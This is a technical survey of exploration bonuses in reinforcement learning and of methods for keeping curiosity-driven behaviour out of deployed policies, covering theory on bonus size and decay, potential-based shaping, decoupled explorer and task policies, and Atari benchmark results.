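# Separating exploration policies from deployed policies to keep curiosity bonuses out of final behaviour

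## Exploration bonuses and the final policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the agent computes for itself when it meets something new or poorly predicted. Researchers add it because many tasks give reward so rarely that the agent would otherwise never find out what earns it. The bonus is only a training aid, and users want the finished system to do its task. A cleaning robot that still detours into unfamiliar rooms after training, for example, wastes its owner's time. Several lines of research therefore try to use novelty-seeking to gather training data while keeping it out of the final policy.

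### Agents, policies and values

Murphy (2024) describes the standard setup in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent receives an observation and uses its policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, to choose an action. The environment then returns a new observation, and a reward function scores the step. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. A value function gives a policy's expected return from a given state. A common variant, Q(s, a), gives the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Many agents pick the action with the highest estimated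 Q, so whatever affects those estimates during training also affects how the agent behaves.

After each step, the learning algorithm moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state. Over many repetitions, these updates spread the value of a reward at the end of a corridor back to the entrance. But this can't begin until the agent has reached the reward at least once, which is difficult when rewards are sparse.

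Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, give the example of a household robot that earns a reward only on reaching the coffee machine. It may need a long run of correct actions before it receives any reward. Rewarding it for getting closer in a straight line can steer it into a dead end. The simplest way to explore is to take a random action some fraction of the time (the ε-greedy method), which works when short random sequences reach a reward. They rarely do in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game that is the field's usual hard case. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the room once every few million.

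A curiosity bonus can determine whether an agent learns a task at all. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in a nine-room maze with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone did not find it in any trial, while those that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

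### The bonus and the mixed objective

The literature calls the task reward extrinsic and the bonus intrinsic. Intrinsic here has a fairly exact sense, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out: the agent can compute the reward from what it observes during its own lifetime, with no access to hidden properties of the environment. The standard recipe adds the two together:

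reward = task reward + λ × bonus

The number λ is the bonus weight. A single policy maximises the expected discounted sum of this combined reward. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) call this the mixed objective in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. Setting λ to zero leaves only the task reward. The method is old, but research on the bonuses themselves continues. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compare 24 intrinsic objectives in a common framework in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*.

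The easiest bonus to understand is based on visit counts. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus is 1/√N(s), which is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. This works on a small grid but not when the agent sees camera images or game screens, because almost none recur exactly and nearly every count stays at one. Researchers then use pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has met something similar.

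A different approach trains a model to predict what the agent will observe next and uses the prediction error as the bonus. Its best-known failure is the noisy-TV problem. Random static is unpredictable, so an agent in front of a television showing it keeps receiving the bonus and has no reason to leave. When Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze, learning slowed drastically. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

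Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced partly in response, changes what the agent has to predict. It uses two neural networks. The target network f gets random weights at the start and never changes. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent has collected so far. The bonus is the remaining error:

bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

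Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error marks an unfamiliar observation. The target's output is a fixed function of the current observation, so there is always a right answer to learn, even if the next observation is random. In practice, though, Hou and colleagues count RND among the methods that need massive amounts of data to filter out noise reliably. To test whether error tracks unfamiliarity, Burda's team trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying share of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit fell as the training data included more examples of it.

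With RND, the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same kind of learner without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The bonus did not raise the score on *Solaris*, another sparse-reward game, where the learner scored 3,282 with it and 3,387 without it.

An exploration bonus can make an agent worse at some games. Chen and colleagues found that RND did far better than training on task reward alone on *Montezuma's Revenge* but far worse on *James Bond*. They show how this can happen with a toy example, a small map with task rewards in the upper part and an empty corridor at the bottom. Every location is new at the start of training and so earns a bonus. The agent can raise its combined reward by moving along the corridor, and learning can settle there even though the task rewards are not hard to find. The best policy for the combined reward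 may therefore not be the best for the task, a difference that theorists have analysed in some detail. There is also no safe setting of λ. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) reports that large bonuses can heavily distort training, small ones fail to produce exploration, and the right size varies with the task.

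### How curiosity reaches the deployed policy

The deployed policy is the one people use or score after training. In the simplest design, it is the last version of the policy that did the exploring. But Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL* that an algorithm can gather data with one policy and deploy another. The benefit of separating the two depends on how the curiosity bonus would otherwise affect the deployed policy, which can happen in three ways.

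A bonus affects the final policy most directly when it is still part of the objective at the end of training. A count bonus of 1/√N(s) shrinks with every visit to a state but reaches zero only after infinitely many visits, and Mark's team found that practical bonuses kept non-trivial values throughout training. Some bonuses stay high on purpose. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) describe one in *Never Give Up*. Part of it depends on a memory that empties at the start of each episode, so an agent can earn a bonus again for reaching a place it has visited thousands of times in earlier episodes. They state that such a bonus will always drive part of the learned policy. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) argue in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus should instead fade to zero by itself once the agent understands its surroundings,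 because a persistent one may pull the trained policy away from the optimum.

The second route is residue, the values or habits that the agent learned from the bonus and keeps after it is removed. For example, an agent may face a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a task reward worth 1. The right door leads to a storeroom with no task reward, but bonuses collected there during training have raised its estimated value to 2. When the engineers set λ to zero, the agent still takes the right door because its estimated value is higher. If learning continues, each visit to the storeroom lowers that estimate until the agent switches to the left door. If learning stops when the bonus is removed, the estimate stays at 2 and the agent keeps taking the right door. An agent that learns action probabilities directly, without ranking actions by value, can keep the same preference as a habit.

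Stored experience can prolong the effect. Many agents keep past steps in a memory, called the replay buffer, and train on them repeatedly. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, note that the usual method computes the bonus when the agent takes the step and stores the combined reward. Such an agent would keep training on old bonuses after its designers had switched off new ones, unless they also removed those from the buffer. The *Never Give Up* team wrote that the exploratory behaviour is part of the value function and cannot easily be turned off. Removal tests, which take the bonus away and observe what the agent does, can show how long the behaviour lasts.

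The third route uses the explorer's data and depends on off-policy learning. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that when an exploratory action turns out badly, an on-policy method updates its estimates with the value of the action the agent took, while an off-policy method can use the value of the best available action instead. The same principle lets one policy learn entirely from steps that another policy took. A task policy can therefore train on an explorer's experience using only the recorded task rewards, which keeps the bonus out of its value estimates.

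The explorer still determines what the record contains. It may have spent most of its time in places that do not matter for the task and collected the task reward only a few times. In one of Mark's illustrations, the original demonstrations reach the goal by going over a wall. An agent with a count bonus finds a way under it, but none of the recorded journeys takes the best path, so the task policy has to piece that path together from fragments. The task policy may also reach situations that the explorer seldom saw, a mismatch that researchers call distribution shift. One standard correction weights each recorded action by the task policy's probability of taking it divided by the explorer's. Schäfer and colleagues warn that these weights can become extremely large or shrink towards zero when the two policies differ a lot.

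Poor exploration data therefore mostly causes the task policy to make mistakes. It doesn't teach the policy to prefer new rooms to familiar ones, unless the training method imitates recorded actions, in which case the policy will also copy the explorer's detours.

### Five families of design

Existing designs fall roughly into five families, which differ in the routes they try to close:

- Turning the bonus down during training, either on a fixed schedule (annealing) or automatically as Chen and colleagues do, is meant to close the live-bonus route.
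- Training two policies side by side, as both Schäfer and colleagues and Whitney and colleagues do, gives the task policy nothing but task reward and so aims at both the live bonus and its residue.
- Retraining on the explorer's data, the method of Mark and colleagues, starts a new policy from scratch after exploration to shut out the live bonus and the residue, and uses deliberately pessimistic value estimates to limit errors that come from thin data.
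- Holding a range of policies in one system, with bonus weights from zero upwards, lets Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues deploy the zero-weight member and so escape the live bonus.
- Searching first and training afterwards, as Ecoffet and colleagues do, builds an archive of visited states with the best route found to each and then trains a policy on high-scoring routes, which avoids the live bonus and its residue and filters what passes through the data.

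The separation between exploratory and final policies is not always complete. In *Never Give Up*, the zero-weight policy shares its network with the exploratory ones so that skills learned while exploring carry over to the task, but this sharing may also carry over some of the bonus's influence. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presents a successor system in which a controller picks among the policies by task score, during both training and evaluation. The policy it picks may therefore have a nonzero bonus weight. No family of methods fully prevents exploration from influencing the final policy through the training data, because something has to choose that data.

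### A low score is not a taste for novelty

Most studies test these designs by measuring how well the deployed policy does its task. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, researchers typically train agents on the combined reward, then measure performance on task reward only. The resulting score is useful in practice, but it is a poor guide to whether the policy still seeks novelty.

A policy values novelty if it prefers an unfamiliar situation to a familiar one when the familiar one is at least as good for the task. A policy can score badly without valuing novelty. An ε-greedy agent that keeps taking random actions at test time will lose points even if it has already seen everything in its environment. A policy may also score badly because the explorer used up the training budget elsewhere, or because of distribution shift.

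High scores can mislead in the other direction, by making an agent look as if it was trained to win when it wasn't. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no access to the game score. One version still earned more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games they tried. In *Breakout*, for instance, every brick the ball knocks out makes the remaining pattern less familiar, so the agent scores points as a by-product of seeking unfamiliar patterns.

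Telling the two apart requires watching what the agent does, and few papers report that. In the paper that introduced RND, Burda and colleagues noted that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often started interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and hopped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggested that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. The agent need not lose points by doing this until it dies. However, the bonus was still switched on, so the behaviour is evidence of a live bonus and doesn't show what would happen without one. To test whether the behaviour would persist, an experimenter has to remove the bonus, offer the agent something new that is useless for the task, and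 compare its choices with those of an agent that never had a bonus.

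## Theory of when a bonus changes the learned policy

Suppose a policy π collects an expected discounted task return V(π) and an expected discounted bonus total C(π). The mixed objective gives it the score V(π) + λC(π). Now compare the best policy for the task, π₁, with a rival π₂ that does worse at the task but finds more novelty. The rival gets the higher score whenever

λ × [C(π₂) − C(π₁)] > V(π₁) − V(π₂)

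If a rival policy earns 2 points less task return than the best task policy but 8 points more bonus, it scores higher overall whenever λ is above 0.25. A small enough λ would keep the best task policy ahead, but working out how small requires knowing both differences in advance. The best task policy stays ahead at every λ only if it also collects at least as much bonus as any rival, and there is usually no reason to expect that.

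Many exploration bonuses shrink as the agent gets used to its surroundings, so the harm may be only a delay. A case with two actions is simple enough that we can calculate the length of the delay.

### How long a shrinking bonus delays the right choice

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1.0 and the agent has tried it 10,000 times, while action B gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent has tried it once. The bonus for each action is λ divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. At each step, the agent takes the action with the higher sum of reward and bonus.

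With λ = 1, A is worth 1.01 to the agent. B starts at 1.5, then drops to 1.21, 1.08 and 1.0 with each try, so the agent takes B three more times before returning to A. With λ = 10, A is worth 1.1 and B starts at 10.5, so the agent takes B 277 more times.

In general, let Δ be the difference in pay, N the number of times the agent has tried A, and n the number of times it has tried B. The agent prefers B as long as λ/√n is greater than Δ + λ/√N, which rearranges to

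n < [λ / (Δ + λ/√N)]²

When N is very large, the right-hand side is close to (λ/Δ)², so doubling λ or halving the gap roughly quadruples the delay. If B's reward were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the agent with λ = 1 would take it 14 more times instead of three. Each untried option needs its own tries, so k options like B take about k(λ/Δ)² steps. If their gaps differ, the total is roughly the sum of their separate (λ/Δ)² terms. With λ = 10 and a hundred copies of B, the agent stays away from A for 27,700 steps.

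After the agent first returns to A, A's bonus keeps shrinking with use, and with λ = 10 the agent tries B again after about fifty steps. These visits become rarer, and the agent tries B at most (λ/Δ)² times in total, which is 400 here.

A learner trained only on the task rewards from the same record compares 1.0 with 0.5 and prefers A immediately, whatever the value of λ. If training stopped during the 277 tries, the deployed mixed-objective policy would take B, while the task-only policy would take A.

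This calculation assumes that a single try reveals B's average reward. If rewards are noisy, an action that averages 1.5 could return 0.5 on one try, so the extra tries are worth making. Theorems about the size of the bonus mostly concern this problem.

### How large a bonus should be and how fast it can shrink

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent that keeps a table of what each action did in each state. It estimates the rewards and transitions from this table, adds a bonus of β/√n to every action, and plans as if the result were the real environment. Here β plays the part of λ. They set it to

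β = (1/(1−γ)) × √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and m is the number of tries after which the agent stops recording new data about an action.

A bonus of this size makes the agent optimistic, meaning that with high probability its estimate for an action never falls below the action's true optimal value. If the agent's plan stays among actions it has tried often, its estimates are accurate and the plan is nearly optimal. Otherwise, the plan will probably lead to a rarely tried action and add to the agent's data, which can happen only a limited number of times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is therefore within ε of optimal on all but about |S|²|A|/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. An algorithm with this kind of guarantee is called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately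 correct" in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent's environment.

The guarantee limits how many bad steps there are but not when they happen, so it is weaker than it may sound for anyone who wants to stop training and use the policy. Because the counts stop at m, the bonus never falls below β/√m, and the proof uses an m large enough that this remaining bonus does little harm.

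The required bonus is also very large. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, the formula gives a β of about 288, while the task's total return can never exceed 100. The theorem requires a far larger m, which raises β further. Strehl and Littman proved that a bonus this large is sufficient, but a smaller one might also work.

*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) proves that an algorithm can't be PAC-MDP if its bonus shrinks too fast, that is, if it never exceeds β/nᵖ for some constant β and some p above 1/2. In at least one environment, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of optimal by a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps.

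The proof also uses two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The other always gives a known reward slightly below 3/4. After n tries, the agent's average for the random action is typically off by about 0.43/√n. A bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n must eventually become smaller than that error. With a bonus of 10/n, for example, the typical error after 10,000 tries is 0.0043 and the bonus is only 0.001. An ordinary run of bad luck can then make the better action look worse than the safe one. The agent switches to the safe action and never switches back, because it gets no new data about the other action.

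A bonus can harm the final policy by fading too early as well as by lasting too long. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about its environment, converge to zero as that uncertainty disappears. But this convergence does not by itself guarantee that the agent has found the best policy.

Whitney and colleagues cite the same paper for the rule that a bonus must decay more slowly than 1/N to guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, but the threshold in the original theorem is 1/√N. A bonus that shrinks like N to the power −0.75 satisfies their rule but decays too fast to meet the theorem's threshold.

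Kolter and Ng still proposed a fast-fading bonus, β/(1+n). They showed that with β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, the agent soon acts almost as well as an ideal Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent weighs every possible environment by its probability and explores only when what it learns is likely to increase its reward within H steps. Matching it is a lower standard than finding the true optimum and needs much less exploration. In the example with actions A and B, an agent with a bonus of 10/(1+n) returns to A after 18 more tries of B instead of 277.

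In practice, even less exploration works better. Kolter and Ng tested both kinds of bonus on a chain of five states with H = 6. Their theorem requires a β of 72, but the best value they found for either bonus was 2.5, and the faster-fading bonus did better. They also note that their negative result describes a rather extreme case, and that even there the agent loses little. More generally, *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) reports that PAC-MDP algorithms tend to over-explore and collect little reward for a long time, so researchers who test them often tune the bonus, which gives up the PAC-MDP guarantee.

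### Bonuses that cancel out

There is a way to add rewards without changing which policy is best, however large they are. Ng, Harada and Russell published it in 1999 under the name potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of many steps, most of the shaping terms cancel. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, as long as the potentials are bounded and any state that ends the run has a potential of zero. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking is unchanged. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the theorem that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward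 if and only if it is optimal without it.

If a storeroom has a potential of 2, the hallway outside it has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9, the agent gets a shaping reward of 1.8 for entering the storeroom. Leaving on the next step gives a reward of −2, which is discounted to −1.8, so the shaping rewards for the detour sum to zero. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for entering but doesn't penalize it for leaving.

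Ordinary exploration bonuses also don't fit the formula because they depend on more than the current state, such as past visits or a network that is still learning. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on these, and gives a method for converting an existing bonus into a potential-based one, called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that under PBIM the agent keeps its bonuses until the last step of the episode, then loses them all. The proof requires that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does later. A follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), describes a more general family of conversions and proves that it includes every optimality-preserving bonus that potential-based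 shaping can produce.

Forbes et al. tested PBIM on two small grid tasks, one with a locked door and one with a cliff. PBIM kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training.

The repayment can be awkwardly large in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the start of a 500-step episode requires a penalty of about 150 at the last step, because discounting makes late rewards count for much less. Once the agent has learned to expect the repayment, the bonus no longer attracts it, so the bonus can encourage exploration only while the agent's value estimates are still wrong. The theorem is also about the optimal policy, so an agent that stops training before it has learned about the repayment may still prefer the storeroom.

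### A bonus that depends only on the state

Some researchers have taken the shaping theorem to prove more than it does. In *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, Malomgré and Simoens (2025) give an agent a bonus for reaching states that resemble those in an expert's recordings. They state that this bonus can't change the set of optimal policies because it depends only on the state. In their appendix proof, they split the total value of a policy into a task part and a bonus part, note that the bonus doesn't depend on the action, and conclude that the bonus part doesn't affect how policies rank.

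The conclusion doesn't follow. The bonus for being in a given state may not depend on the action, but actions determine which states the agent reaches next. According to the appendix itself, the bonus part depends on the states a policy visits. Different policies therefore collect different total bonuses, and the inequality at the start of this section still applies.

An example in the same appendix works as a counterexample. Six states stand in a row, and the agent can move left or right. The first three states and the last each give a bonus of 1 per visit. The last also gives a task reward of 10 and ends the run. With γ = 0.99, the value in the paper's experiments, an agent that walks straight to the end collects 9.5 in task reward and 3.9 in bonus. An agent that moves back and forth among the first three states forever collects no task reward and 100 in bonus. This second policy has the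 higher combined score for any bonus weight above about 0.1. At a weight of 1, it has the higher score whenever γ is above about 0.88.

Malomgré and Simoens present the example as a pitfall in which an agent can get stuck, without noting that it contradicts their proof. They report a similar result for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, which stayed near its starting point because their model detected expert-like states there but few farther away. In the main text, they add that the optimum is unchanged if the bonus decays to zero, which is true of any bonus because only the task reward is left at the end.

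Potential-based shaping would fix the problem in this example. If the designer used the same numbers as potentials and set the final state's potential to zero, both policies would receive a total of −1 from shaping, and the policy that walks to the end would have the higher return.

### Learning the task from an explorer's data

The alternative to designing a harmless bonus is to train a separate task policy without it. The main theoretical support for this comes from Q-learning, an off-policy method with the following update:

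Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is the step size. If r is the task reward, neither λ nor the policy that chose the action appears in the update. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the optimal values no matter how the agent chose its actions, provided that the rewards are bounded, the learner keeps a separate table entry for every action in every state, and the data include each of those actions infinitely often. The step sizes must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

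A curiosity-driven explorer that keeps trying every action would meet the condition on data. But real training runs are finite, and modern agents replace the table with a neural network, for which the proof no longer holds. In practice, we can claim only that training on the task reward alone removes the bias from the bonus, not the errors caused by limited data. In the two-action example, the task-only learner would prefer A even if B were the better action and its single trial had been unlucky.

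So the explorer's job is to collect whatever the task policy needs. Şimşek and Barto (2006), in *An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration*, asked how an agent should act if it only wants to learn a good policy for later and doesn't care what it earns in the meantime. They treated the learning process as a decision problem of its own. Its state includes both the agent's location and everything the agent has learned so far. After each step, the explorer's reward is the improvement in the task policy:

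reward = value of the new task policy − value of the old task policy

These differences cancel as potentials do, so without discounting they sum to the value of the final task policy minus the value of the first one. An explorer that maximises this sum over a fixed number of steps therefore produces the best task policy obtainable in that many steps.

No one can compute this exactly, because the true value of a policy is unknown and the number of possible states of knowledge is vast. Şimşek and Barto used an approximation with two value functions. The first, the task value function, learns from the task reward in the usual way. Each time its estimates change, their total increase across all states becomes the reward for the second value function, which chooses the actions. A small penalty per step encourages the explorer to move on. The task value estimates must start low because the method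 counts every increase as progress.

They tested this in a maze whose exits gave rewards of 1, 2 or 5, and where 10% of moves went in a random direction. Averaged over 30 trials, the task policy improved faster than it did with random exploration, with a rule that picked the least-tried action, or with the step penalty alone. The exploration policy stayed persistently in areas where the value estimates were still rising, which spread the value of the exits back through the maze. This helps training but would be useless in a finished agent, which follows the task value function instead.

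Şimşek and Barto's explorer has access to the task reward, even though it isn't trying to collect it. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jin and colleagues have their agent explore without any reward function, and somebody supplies one afterwards. The data must then be good enough to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward function, with no further exploration. For each state, their algorithm assigns a reward to that state alone and trains a policy to reach it as often as possible. These policies then collect the data. States that no policy can reach often may remain poorly explored, but because they are rarely reached, they can't add much to any policy's return.

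When the reward is known from the start, learning to within ε of optimal takes on the order of |S||A|H²/ε² episodes, where H is now the length of an episode. Jin and colleagues proved that exploring without it costs a further factor of |S|:

|S|²|A|H²/ε²

With 100 states, that means about 100 times as much data. The extra data is needed to prepare for every possible task, so a designer who already knows the task can do without it. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the extra factor also disappears for a fixed list of N candidate reward functions, where the data needed grows only with the logarithm of N.

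The same paper describes a reward-free method by Ménard and colleagues that uses a bonus of 1/n instead of the classical 1/√n and needs less data than earlier methods. Kolter and Ng had shown that a bonus that shrinks this fast can trap an agent on an inferior action. Their agent got trapped by comparing an unlucky reward estimate with a safe alternative. A reward-free explorer has no reward estimates to compare, so it can't get trapped this way. Separating the two policies therefore lets the bonus fade faster.

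### Explorers that maximise their bonus and still miss things

Reward-free exploration comes with a proof that the data will be good enough. Most curiosity bonuses have no such proof, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) gives a reason to worry about them. It examines what policies find out when they maximise common bonuses perfectly.

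The main example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display blank. Playing shows random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. In both cases, the agent hears the alarm if it rings. Inspecting is clearly more informative, because someone with the inspecting agent's record could realistically imitate the display by drawing random digits, whereas the playing agent's record doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ever ring.

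Several standard bonuses nevertheless favour playing. With a count-based bonus, every optimal policy skips the inspection if the agent sums its bonus over 64 or more steps, because the display keeps producing varied observations. Two bonuses for hard-to-predict observations have the same effect at every discount factor. So does empowerment, which rewards the agent for influencing what it observes next.

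How much a task policy would lose depends on the task. Under the paper's strict standard, a record is sufficient only if it works in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings extremely late. But on average, the playing agent soon catches up. Under the paper's assumptions about how likely each delay is, ten silent checks bring the chance of a later alarm below one in a thousand. The loss is more serious in another example, which has three states and one unknown fact about how the environment works. Maximising the entropy of state visits, a popular way to make an explorer spread out, leads the agent to a random state, where it stays without testing that fact, so a task policy trained on the record could only guess it.

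Rewarding information gain does better, favouring inspection at every discount factor below 1. Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each a nonzero probability, and some policy can learn everything relevant. Then every policy that maximises total undiscounted information gain is as informative as possible. Two apparently similar bonuses, which use other measures of how far the agent's beliefs move, lack this property. They can give more total reward for learning three facts one at a time than for learning four at once, because several small changes in belief add up to more than one large change.

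Viteri and colleagues analysed perfect maximisers, but an agent in training is not one. It may inspect the machine many times before it settles on playing, and its stored data would then contain the answer. Their result therefore applies most directly to an explorer that finishes learning before it collects the data. They also show that even the best possible explorer can't always help. In one environment with two unknown facts, the agent's first action reveals the fact it chooses, and no later action reveals the other, so no policy trained on a single run can solve a task that depends on both.

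## Experiments that fade the bonus out

An engineer who wants to keep a single main learner can reduce the bonus in three ways. The simplest is to hold λ constant and rely on the bonus to shrink as the agent gets used to its surroundings. The engineer can also lower λ on a schedule fixed before training, or let the training program adjust λ according to how well the agent does at the task. Researchers have tested all three, mostly by comparing game scores.

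### Leaving the bonus to shrink by itself

Most curiosity bonuses have some fading built in. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* that a constant λ still gives novelty the same weight whether or not it leads towards task reward.

Rescaling the bonus can also undo the fading. Nguyen and Nguyen's own agent subtracts the mean from the prediction errors in each batch of experience, divides by their standard deviation, and adds a bonus for every error above average. If all the errors halve, the bonuses stay the same. The agent therefore keeps receiving bonuses long after its surroundings have become familiar.

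Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested several bonuses with a constant λ in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) and found that the bonuses typically hurt performance on easier Atari games. The same team extended the work to 60 games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021). They trained Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, with each of four bonuses: two kinds of pseudo-count bonus, RND, and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards errors in predicting the effects of the agent's own actions. For comparison, they also trained Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration and no bonus.

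On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the team had tuned the four bonuses, three reached about 5,000 points and ε-greedy did poorly. On six other games known to be hard to explore, the bonuses gave no visible advantage, and ε-greedy clearly beat them on *Gravitar*. Across all 60 games, gains on some roughly cancelled losses on others. Retuning two of the bonuses on five different games did not change this. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide part of the bonus's benefit, because it replays rare but important steps more often than ordinary ones.

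More training did not repair the damage from a shrinking bonus in *Robotank*, where one pseudo-count agent scored 1.8 after 10 million frames, against 22.5 for ε-greedy, and 4.6 after 50 million, against 62.2. But in *Seaquest*, an agent with the same bonus scored 19,228 after 50 million frames, against 4,916 for ε-greedy. When the team extended training to a billion frames, the hard games mostly showed no benefit. The team suggests that the bonus may collapse once an agent stops making progress, leaving it little reason to explore. So a bonus that shrinks by itself may last too long in one game and disappear too early in another.

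Schäfer and colleagues directly tested how the speed of fading affects training. They trained ordinary single-policy agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), two standard methods that learn action probabilities. They used two environments, DeepSea and Hallway. DeepSea was a ten-by-ten grid in which the agent moves down a row at each step and must go right every time to reach the reward in the far corner. An agent acting at random gets there about once in a thousand episodes. Hallway had a goal ten cells to the right of the start and ten empty cells beyond it. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and another 1 for every ten steps it stayed there. Seeking novelty helps the agent reach the reward in DeepSea, but in Hallway it leads the agent past the goal into the empty cells.

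Schäfer's team first varied λ from 0.01 to 100. In Hallway, agents learned nothing significant at either extreme, and even small changes could decide whether an agent learned at all. The team also argue that searching for a good setting is itself a form of exploration. A setting that researchers pick after many trials may steer the agent towards the solution, so some of the results they credit to the bonus may come from the search.

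One experiment varied the predictor's learning rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ to change how fast prediction-based bonuses faded. The bonuses had too little effect on exploration when they faded quickly and disrupted training when they faded slowly. A2C worked across a wider range of rates than PPO.

For count-based bonuses, they varied how much each visit added to the count, from 0.01 to 100. This is a less direct test of fading speed. If each visit adds c and the count starts at zero, the bonus after n visits is

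1/√(cn) = (1/√c) × (1/√n)

Adding 100 per visit therefore has the same effect as dividing λ by 10. The bonus is smaller, but it shrinks in the same proportion with each visit, so the count-based results are better read as a second test of the bonus's size.

The sweeps also averaged 100 evaluations spread over training, so a setting could score low because the agent learned late, even if its final policy was good.

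In Hallway, most of the single-policy agents learned to reach the goal and then stepped back and forth between it and the cell to its left. A2C with a count bonus averaged 0.85, which is what this pacing earns: 1 for the goal, minus 0.10 for ten steps right and 0.05 for five returns. Staying still costs 0.01 per step and earns nothing until the tenth, so Schäfer's team think the agents rarely discovered that it was worthwhile. Some policies that learned from task reward alone also paced, so a policy can develop this habit without a bonus in its objective, although it would be easy to mistake for a leftover effect of the bonus.

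### Lowering the weight on a fixed schedule

Chen and colleagues built Decay-RND, a version of RND in which the weight on the curiosity bonus falls linearly from a preset maximum to a preset minimum, then stays there. They based the schedule on the one an earlier Atari agent used to reduce its random actions. The formula in their paper makes the weight rise over time, which contradicts their description and is probably a misprint.

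Decay-RND fades the bonus and also rescales the task rewards. On *James Bond*, rescaling alone was enough to fix the poor performance of a constant bonus. RND with a constant weight scored 3,972 without rescaling and 13,474 with it, while Decay-RND scored 12,322 and an agent trained on task reward alone scored 13,416. Fading made more difference on *Star Gunner*, where Decay-RND scored 32,326 and the rescaled constant-weight agent scored 16,885.

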